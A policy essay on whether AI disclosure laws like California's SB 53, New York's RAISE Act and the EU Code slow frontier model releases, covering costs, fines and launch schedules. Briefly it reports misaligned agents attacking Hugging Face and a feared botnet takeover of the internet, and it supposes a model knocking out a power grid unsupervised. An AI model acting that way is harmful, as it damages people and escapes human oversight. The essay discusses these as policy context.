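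Federal action in 2026 shows how government control can delay or interrupt access to models. A voluntary framework that the White House ordered in June would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) reports that in the following weeks an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted rollout. She complains that the government published no criteria or timelines for any of these measures. Outsiders can count the days because users' access depended on a government decision. SB 53 gives California no comparable decision to make.

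Disclosure law may come to take more of developers' time, because California has so far trusted developers more than it has verified what they disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models, and they treat how much detail frameworks should contain as undecided. They also call SB 53 a first step and expect more policy to follow. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the bill as a framework for independent assessments of AI systems. If the state made such an assessment a condition of release, the supporters' argument that developers need no permission to release a model would no longer hold.

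### Who has to comply

The revenue threshold is the supporters' reply to the complaint that compliance costs fall hardest on startups. Wiener's office said SB 53 would apply only to a small number of well-resourced companies. Brookings puts the number at about five to eight, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS arrives at a smaller figure from the estimates of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train models. As of May 2026 Epoch listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. (Brookings thought that no model had yet reached the threshold, which these estimates contradict.)

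Brookings' count of companies is probably closer to the truth, since developers seldom disclose how much computation they use in training and Epoch can't estimate it for every model. Anthropic had no model among the three, yet it published a plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By any of these counts, the full duties apply to almost no AI startups in the state.

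The EU's threshold covers more models than California's, and Epoch's list has around 15 that fall between the two. Brookings also reports that some venture capital investors worry that even companies outside SB 53 will face higher costs, because customers and buyers may come to expect the same paperwork from them. That could well happen, but a startup writing a risk report to win a contract could still release its model before finishing the report.

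### The common floor

In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic also warned that without the law, competition could give companies growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day, and their safety tests would take three weeks. If one skips the tests, it reaches customers three weeks earlier, and the other has a reason to cut its own tests next time. SB 53 requires every large developer to disclose, so a careful company no longer falls behind its competitors by disclosing.

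Tran gives xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting, as an example of a company that the law would bring up to this minimum standard. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described California and New York as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on any.

But SB 53 sets a minimum for disclosure and leaves testing to the developer. In the example, the hurried company could adopt a framework that calls for two days of tests, run them, publish a short summary and still launch almost three weeks ahead. It would have to disclose how little it tested, but that would restrain it only if customers, journalists and its own staff reacted to a weak report strongly enough to outweigh a three-week lead.

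The argument that the laws set a common floor also conflicts with the claim that they cause no delay. If a law makes a company run tests it would have skipped, its model comes out later, and supporters should count that as a delay even if they think it worthwhile. Anthropic feared that competition would wear down its testing program. If that would have happened without SB 53, the law has preserved some weeks of testing, and its effect should be measured against the shorter program Anthropic would otherwise have had. Supporters can consistently say that the laws add little time to what careful companies did in 2025, but not that the laws prevent a race to cut corners without delaying anyone's release.

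### Support from former critics

CSIS found that, among the state bills it followed up to June 2026, modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. After California's SB 53 set a benchmark that companies could accept, later bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved toward its text. Illinois, with its compulsory audits, is an exception.

The pattern is some evidence that the surviving duties impose little burden, since companies had many chances to fight them and concentrated on the parts they disliked most. But it is far from proof, because a bill can pass over industry opposition if its sponsors have the votes. Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies put millions of dollars into a late campaign against SB 53. They may have been more worried about future laws than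 about this one, but the spending is some reason to doubt that SB 53 only required what they already did.

Tran lists Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, among the opponents of the earlier SB 1047 who praised SB 53 as more balanced. In October 2026, John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

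Bailey doesn't speak for all his colleagues. A month earlier, Howell's *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) urged AI leaders to look for solutions within their own companies instead of passing the problem to politicians. In December, Howell's *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) argued that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models. Bailey's support still has some value as evidence, because a writer at such an institute has little reason to play down the burden of a regulation. But he argues that disclosure is a better design than detailed rules, and one can accept that without knowing how many days disclosure takes.

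These endorsements are also not all independent. Cuéllar helped to lead the working group that proposed "trust but verify", then helped to write the Carnegie report on putting it into practice, and has since joined Anthropic. Ball advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI. CSIS notes that Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California report and was a vice-chair of the EU Code's working group on transparency. All three are leading experts, but when a small circle of experts and companies shapes the rules in several places, we should expect the rules to agree whether or not following them takes much time.

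### Who gains, and what compulsion adds

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because a company that already pays for evaluators and long system cards gains when its rivals have to pay for them too. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, from the polemical newsletter Malone News, compares such companies to the big Chicago meatpackers of 1906, which supported federal inspection that taxpayers funded and that burdened smaller competitors. The comparison fits SB 53 only loosely, because the rivals that bear most of its cost are also large companies.

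Some of the bill's supporters had nothing to gain in the market. KQED reports that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups asked Newsom to support it. Anthropic also wanted the law to require more detail about tests and let regulators update the rules, which would have added to its own work. Anthropic's self-interest is a reason to check its claim about existing practice against other companies' records, but not a reason to think the claim is false.

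A harder objection is that the same document can take longer to produce once the law requires it. When system cards were voluntary, a company in a hurry could launch a model and publish the card the following week, or leave out a test its researchers still disputed. Under SB 53 a missing report is a violation from the first day of deployment, so the slowest part of the report can now set the launch date. The practice looks unchanged from outside because the company still publishes a card, but it can no longer legally publish the card late.

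Errors also carry a legal risk that they did not carry before, or at least a clearer one. Supporters can reply that the risk is low, given SB 53's good-faith exemption and small fines. New York, like California, gives private parties no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Public promises may already have carried some legal risk. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break the voluntary commitments they announced with the White House in 2026. If that is right, a company's lawyers already had some reason to read a system card before it was published, and SB 53 added a deadline.

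## The case that the laws are too weak to slow anything, and that some slowing is wanted

Some safety advocates agree with the governors that these laws barely slow AI development, and they count this as a defect.

People who make this case don't all want the same thing. Legal scholars and advocacy groups mostly want a law that could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Many people who build the models want the whole field to advance more slowly, including the research that companies do before any release. Someone could want the state to block dangerous models and still hope that safe ones come out as fast as possible.

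### Limits that a company sets for itself

In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a paper arguing that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. ARI called the law a good first step toward transparency, but its main objection was that the law holds companies to their commitments without requiring those commitments to be adequate. A developer could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If it then found a serious risk in a model already in use, the statute itself would not require it to reduce that risk.

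ARI also pointed out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and its newest model gives such help in testing. Releasing the model would be a violation. But if the developer first rewrote the framework to require only extra monitoring for such a model, the release would appear to be lawful. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for it, so the public might not learn of the looser limit until after the release. The developer would still have to summarize its risk assessment in the transparency report, which would make the problem hard to hide completely.

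Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, from January 2026, criticizes SB 53 for not defining an adequate risk assessment and for letting a developer deploy a model that fails the developer's own tests. It argues that publicity is unlikely to make up for this, since financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and environmental impact statements have not halted ecological damage. These comparisons are loose, because they show that disclosure was not enough, not that it changed nothing.

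The environmental example also seems to conflict with OpenAI's warning that California's environmental reviews could cause delay. Both could be right, because a review can delay a project without making it any cleaner. Another objection in the critique is that people injured by a model cannot sue under SB 53.

SB 53 has no systematic way to check that companies do what they promised. ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and so to reach only fairly egregious cases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that any developer that wanted to could game a required risk report. He notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its older voluntary safety policy, and takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for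 real". Having two documents doesn't make either one meaningless, but if the commitments in the legal document are weaker, California can enforce only those.

These objections apply less to the EU, where the AI Act itself requires companies to mitigate risks and the Commission can call on a provider to withdraw a model.

### What legislators removed

The critics also blame the negotiations for the laws' weakness. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, and that safety and liability provisions were traded away in the final law. New York weakened its bill more than California did. ARI's paper had recommended the RAISE Act as a stronger model because the bill then barred releases that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Within five months, New York had replaced that text with one close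 to SB 53.

Of the provisions that were cut, New York's ban would probably have slowed releases the most. A developer that feared a court might later call its release unreasonable could have tested for several more weeks or held the model back. California's cuts probably had less effect on release dates in 2026, since the audits were years away and a larger fine matters only to a company that thinks it might break the law. But public reports on internal use could have put companies under pressure before a model came out.

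### The fines beside a developer's revenue

The Stanford critique says that SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation "may prove trivial" to the companies the law covers. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, which drew on the company's filing for a stock market listing. A $1 million fine is about 0.02% of that revenue, or just under two hours' worth on average. New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is less than six hours' worth.

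Anthropic has since grown so much that even these figures overstate the burden. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, which is about $184 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes.

A developer willing to break the law would compare the fine with the cost of waiting. Holding back a new model doesn't stop sales of the old ones, so a day's delay costs far less than a day's revenue. But if it cost Anthropic even 1% of a day's revenue, the company would lose $1.8 million, more than California's maximum fine for one violation. On money alone, it would do better to launch on time and pay the fine.

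California's attorney general could claim several violations over one launch, such as a missing report, a misleading statement and a breach of the framework. Even ten maximum fines would cost Anthropic only about 80 minutes of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The lawsuit itself is presumably the larger deterrent, because it could frighten customers and investors whatever the size of the penalty. The EU's fines are much heavier, at up to 3% of annual turnover, which is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size.

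### Why some developers want a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If AI models do most of the work of building their successors, AI capabilities may improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them.

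The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They wrote, in a passage reproduced in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes this as a request for the ability to brake if necessary. The signatories did not ask for a pause. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies then endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

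Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers might both prefer to slow down together. But if only one does, it loses customers while its rival keeps developing the same risky technology, so neither slows down. Publishing safety frameworks doesn't solve this, because a company can't learn from its rival's framework how fast that rival is training its next model.

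In September, Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what a misaligned group of more capable models might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

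Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. He argued that researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. If a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, they could use that time to make models safer. This benefit depends on companies using the time that way. Amodei acknowledges in the same essay that delay also does harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure many more diseases.

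His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

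Disclosure is only a small part of this plan. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In November he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with risk assessments as one of five principles. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the others include a government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

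That waiting period would apply to research, whereas SB 53's transparency report is due when a model reaches outsiders. A company that spent an extra fortnight on the report could meanwhile use the finished model internally to write code and run experiments for the next one, so the research that worries Amodei would not slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a different worry. He told a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, Axios reports. A later release might help with that, because software companies could use the extra weeks to fix flaws before attackers used the model to find them. But a fortnight is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

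Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak as well. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Others suspect his motives because Anthropic was preparing to go public when he wrote. In late October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interpreted the company's filing as saying that, apart from admitting evaluators, it would not slow down unless its rivals did. A month later, Anthropic went further and announced a delay to training its next model. That is some evidence against the suspicion, though it doesn't show that one company would sustain a long slowdown.

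### Whether disclosure could slow development later

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives a reason not to dismiss disclosure laws for having little immediate effect. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have missed the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, hoping that the evidence they produced would help legislators write better-targeted rules later. By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for those rules, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse releases, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The legislative proposal summarized in the paper keeps the frameworks and system cards that California and New York require, and adds regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

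If that happens, SB 53 could slow development indirectly, through a stricter law that its reports helped justify. Industry groups fear this same process when they warn that reporting rules will grow into approval rules.

There is little sign so far that the statutes supplied the evidence. Amodei's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities Anthropic would probably have disclosed anyway, since it published system cards before any law required them. The Hugging Face attack did much to strengthen the case for stricter regulation, but SB 53's incident rules did not cover it. California's first official summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so the laws have had little time to produce evidence that companies would otherwise have kept private.

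Public scrutiny might work sooner. The Stanford critique describes, and then rejects, the theory that investors and customers will abandon companies that disclose bad practices, so companies will behave better to protect their reputations. Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports can bind anyone, but finds that they often reveal facts that embarrass the companies. Staff may matter more than customers. In his November essay, Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from this story, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. It works best on companies that care what safety-minded researchers think of them.

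### Whether slowing in one place would only shift the lead

A slowdown in only one country could also leave the most dangerous models to developers elsewhere. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while American companies slow down. In response to his September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

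How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in August 2026 that open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind. If he is right, American companies that slowed on their own by a year or two could lose their lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if it is judged by whether Chinese developers would push the frontier much further after catching up.

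The objection is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand, because a delay of a few days at most can't erase a lead of several months. It is stronger against the stricter laws that the critics want, which would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every powerful new American model. Chinese developers would face no such wait unless their own government imposed one.

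## Does preparing the disclosures hold up a release?

Preparing a risk report takes work, but people disagree about whether it delays the release of a finished model. Project managers call the chain of tasks that sets a project's earliest finishing date its critical path. Extra work adds expense, but it delays the project only if it is on that path.

### A worked release schedule

Before a launch, a developer trains the model, tests it for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards against whatever the tests find (mitigation), tests it again and writes up the results. Meanwhile, other teams prepare the product and the servers. Writers can draft much of the report while the tests are running, but they can't finish it until the last test ends.

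Suppose training ends on day 0. The durations in this example are hypothetical. The first tests run until day 21, mitigation until day 35, and the second tests until day 42. The writers have been drafting the report since the first tests. They need three more days to add the final results, and the lawyers need two days to approve the text, so the report is ready on day 47. The product and servers aren't ready until day 49, so the model launches that day, as it would have without a report.

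Let T be the day the tests finish, P the day the product and servers are ready, and R the day the report is ready. Then:

$$\text{delay} = \max\bigl(0,\; R - \max(T, P)\bigr)$$

The rows below the first change one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative case | Tests finish (T) | Product ready (P) | Report ready (R) | Launch without a report | Launch with a report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
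| As described above | Day 42 | Day 49 | Day 47 | Day 49 | Day 49 | None |
| Lawyers take seven days instead of two | Day 42 | Day 49 | Day 52 | Day 49 | Day 52 | 3 days |
| Product and servers are ready early | Day 42 | Day 40 | Day 47 | Day 42 | Day 47 | 5 days |
| Nobody starts writing until the tests end, and writing takes 15 days | Day 42 | Day 49 | Day 59 | Day 49 | Day 59 | 10 days |

These delays come from having a report at all, and the law may be responsible for only part of them. When the servers are ready early, the report delays the launch by five days, from day 42 to day 47. Without SB 53, the company might still have held the launch until day 45 for a voluntary system card that no lawyer had to approve, in which case the law added two days. If it would instead have launched on day 42 and published the card later, the law added all five.

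A company writing its first report is the most likely to face the ten-day delay. This would probably happen only once, because the company could start drafting earlier next time. If the final tests reveal a new danger, the report will be late too, but the company will be holding the launch until it has a safeguard.

The EU Code makes this sort of delay less likely. In the first case, a signatory in good standing would need to send only the interim Model Report by day 49 and the full version by day 70.

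A company that releases models often could face delays even if no single report is slow. If one legal team needs ten working days for each report and the company finishes a model every seven, the reports will pile up. The company can fix this by paying for more legal staff.

### What the cost estimates measure

No developer appears to have published how much money or how many hours it has spent complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU Code. The available figures are forecasts, and most are for an earlier draft or a different rule.

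California's legislative analysts estimated what SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. In August 2025 the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, for eight staff and outside consultants. Part of that money was for handling incident reports, which the final law sends to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

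The most specific estimate for New York comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), which opposed the RAISE bill. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the nonprofit AEI, asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He took the wide spread as a sign that the compliance burden was unpredictable, but it may only mean that chatbots are bad at estimating it.

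*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document produced with the chatbot Claude and posted online, breaks a similar estimate down by task. It gives a first-year total of 2,100 to 2,800 hours, although its items add up to 1,900 to 2,600. About a quarter of those hours are for outside audits and employee protections. New York dropped the audits, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the state also removed the protections specific to frontier developers. The document includes no hours for the report that the final law requires on each new model, so we can't use it to estimate how much work would fall in the days before a launch.

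Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a comparable federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to it every quarter. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the CCIA all called this a significant underestimate. Those groups represent companies that would rather not file reports, but official estimates also have a poor record. Rinehart cites a review of 200 of them by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The review found that one had understated the burden by as much as $270 million and another had overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

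The most detailed calculation is for Europe. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model, with the lowest share for the largest models. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted stricter rules than negotiators were then considering, so it had a reason to show that compliance was cheap. But its assumptions tended to raise the estimate. It used the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding one under consideration, and assumed San Francisco salaries and a model that failed its first outside evaluation and needed a second. It drew on interviews, published salaries and the costs of similar checks on cars and medical devices.

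For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the memo allows about €644,000 for extra internal evaluation, €410,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total, about €1.4 million, is roughly 0.07% of an investment of almost €2 billion. But nearly all of that investment is for chips and other hardware, which the company can reuse for later models. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a supporter of the bill, cites an estimate that a training run of this size would have cost $70 million in mid-2024. The memo's compliance total would be about 2% of that cost, which is still small.

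The memo's staffing assumption matters more for launch dates than its cost estimates. The memo assumes that five extra people would spend three months evaluating a model trained with 10^24 operations, and over five months evaluating one trained with 10^26. If they started only when training ended and the launch had to wait for them, compliance could cost 0.07% of the investment and still delay the model by five months. If they worked during training and alongside the existing testers, the delay could be zero. The memo doesn't say when they would work, and its cost estimates are for a draft that differs from the final Act.

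Some other cost figures have little to do with frontier models. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a newsletter article, cites a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year afterwards, but that estimate is for high-risk AI systems, which another part of the Act covers. The article also notes that the Code gives no cost, saying only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warns that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules will cost small businesses nearly $16,000 a year. Miles Brundage's expert opinion, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, was that the most intensive duties were "(mostly) feasible for big companies", but he gave no figure.

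The highest of these estimates, the top of Rinehart's range, would come to $843,000 if each hour cost $300, which is my assumption. That is about 1.2% of the $70 million training run and less than 0.02% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so the expense is unlikely to slow a company of that size. But a company can't always speed up a review by hiring more lawyers.

### What developers published before and after the laws

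In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

The laws seem to have made the frameworks longer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The institute criticizes some for still lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The timing suggests that the laws caused at least some of the extra writing, though the companies also had reason to revise the frameworks because their models were becoming more dangerous.

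Some companies, including Anthropic with its Frontier Compliance Framework, wrote a separate document for the law. OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to the website TensorFeed, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy. Writing these documents was new work, which counts against the claim that the laws only codified existing practice. But a company writes a framework once and then reviews it every year, so it can do most of the work between launches.

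The report on each model is more likely to affect a launch date. For companies that already published system cards, SB 53's main change was the deadline. One could look for an effect by comparing the launch date of every frontier model since 2023 with the date its card first appeared online, but no published study appears to have done so.

Even that comparison wouldn't show whether preparing the cards delays a launch. Suppose a company used to publish its cards a week after launch and now publishes them on launch day. It may have written the cards a week sooner or launched the models a week later. The company's internal schedule could show which, particularly if it recorded when everything except the card was ready.

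### When the document is missing

Europe offers a more direct test, because some companies seem to have released models without the training-content summary that the AI Act requires. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looked for these summaries just after enforcement began in August 2026. It found 39 and had evaluated 38 of them when it published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By its preliminary count, another 20 models should have had a summary but didn't. That count excludes older models, which have until 2027 to comply.

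If the count is right, about a third of the models that needed a summary were on the market without one, so not having a summary evidently did not stop their release.

The true number could be lower than 20. The researchers had trouble finding summaries that did exist, and came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral on separate pages almost by accident. They also couldn't always tell which models a summary covered. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers concede that OpenAI may not need a second summary if Sol is built on Luna and doesn't differ much from it. Among Chinese providers, they found a summary only from MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models.

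Most of the published summaries were thin. The lab gave them mainly a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the official template asks for this. Summaries this vague probably didn't take long to write. The lab also says that many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began. If some of those summaries were for models already on sale, their providers were working to the enforcement deadline, not the models' launch dates.

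This evidence is limited because a summary of training data isn't a risk report, and a company might take a missing Model Report more seriously. Noncompliance by some companies also doesn't show how long the duty delays those that comply. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries even for models in the same family, so if any launch waited for a summary, it was more likely to be one of theirs. The count does show that the Act doesn't physically keep a model off the market until its paperwork is complete.

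A similar count of California's transparency reports would be a stricter test, because the attorney general has been able to seek penalties from large frontier developers since the law took effect.

The EU's rules have left few visible traces among smaller developers, who are far more numerous. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched public pages on Hugging Face, where developers share models, datasets and small applications. They collected everything created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine. Of more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe each item), only 1,394, or 0.033%, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way.

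Two researchers classified the mentions by hand and agreed on 96% of them. In 1,129 of the 1,394 cards, the owner either claimed to comply or said who was responsible for complying, often in a sentence or two. Few of these owners explained how they complied. In nine cards, the owner claimed that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One of those owners relied on a computing threshold that appears in the Commission's non-binding guidelines but not in the Act.

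The study doesn't show that documentation has improved. It found a card for 66% of models, whereas an earlier study by other researchers found one for fewer than half, but the new count includes any card file, even an empty one. Even if documentation has improved, developers had many reasons besides the Act to write more cards. A search for the Act's name misses documents that meet its requirements without mentioning it. Hardly any of the models are in the systemic-risk class, and many are free and open-source, so their developers have fewer duties under the Act.

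The researchers found one case in which the Act affected whether a model was available. The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced that they had retired both, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026 and partly to simplify their range. Retiring an old model can be cheaper than documenting it. But retiring old models doesn't delay new ones, and the owners might have retired these two before long anyway.

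### Work that serves several laws, and work that each law repeats

Even if writing one report rarely delays a launch, writing several might, and this is the part of OpenAI's patchwork argument that bears on release dates. When separate teams write the reports at the same time, the launch can go ahead once the slowest one is finished. For example, if three teams each need five days after the final test, all three reports are ready in five days. The delay can be longer if the same few people have to write or approve every report.

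The laws also largely cover the same companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter said they had assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Brookings counted 5 to 8 companies covered by SB 53. Each company can have one team gather the test results for every jurisdiction.

| Work | When it is due | How much can the company reuse? |
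|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Before launch | Most of it; the EU also covers some societal risks |
| Safety framework | Before the duties apply, then a regular review | Nearly all of it between California and New York; the EU asks for more |
| Report on each model | By launch, or up to 15 business days later for the full EU version | One system card serves both states; the EU's Model Report is separate but can draw on it |
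| Training-content summary | By release in the EU | EU only |
| Disclosure statement and fee | Before operating in New York, then a renewal every two years | New York only |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Usually every quarter | The analysis, but each state needs its own filing |
| Incident reports | After an incident | The investigation, but the deadlines differ |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2028 | Illinois only, so far |

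The two state laws require little duplicate work before a launch because one system card can serve both. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies preparing for New York's law to check whether their existing frameworks meet its requirements. Brookings doubts that companies will keep different safety practices in different states. *SB 53 FAQs* argued in 2025 that California's law would add "minimal" cost for a company already meeting the bills then pending in New York and Michigan. Its author was promoting SB 53, but the claim is easier to believe now that New York has adopted much of California's text.

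New York's disclosure statement is the only filing a company must have in place before it can launch there. But a company can file it months ahead and use it for every model it releases over the next two years.

The EU requires more separate work. A developer can copy test results from its system card into the Model Report, but it also has to justify its decision to proceed and cover the EU's wider list of risks. If it hasn't tested for the additional risks, it has to do so before release. That testing would be a more plausible cause of delay than the writing.

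The Code reduces some of this work for similar models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic releasing the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude at once. In this example, if the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has very little left to do for those two. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 similarly let a developer repeat an earlier answer in a transparency report if the reasoning behind it had not materially changed. Developers presumably reuse answers under the final law too, at least when a new model resembles the last one.

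The laws differ most on incident reporting. Suppose that on 1 March a developer confirms that its model, acting without meaningful human supervision, has knocked out a power grid and caused more than $1 billion in damage. The EU Code's deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is two days, so the first report is due on 3 March. New York's deadline is 72 hours, which ends on 4 March, and California's is 15 days, which ends on 16 March. The developer needs only one investigation, but must send its findings to three authorities and may have to update the early reports as it learns more.

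A company that operates in both states therefore gains little from California's longer deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the vetoed SB 1047 had a 72-hour limit, which California relaxed to 15 days in SB 53. New York has in effect restored the shorter limit for any incident that both states cover. Both laws offer some relief. According to Cooley, a developer may be able to report an incident to a federal authority instead, although in New York it must send the regulator a copy at the same time.

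Handling these differences takes staff time. But a company files an incident report after the event, so the report could delay the next launch only by occupying people whom the launch needs. A company dealing with a disaster of this size would probably have postponed the launch already.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired the Illinois framework, but Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors don't yet have a settled way to do these audits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders had assessed companies' compliance with their frameworks only to a limited extent, partly because there were no standardised external audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, two years later than Illinois. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the 2030 start was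 meant to give a young audit industry time to grow.

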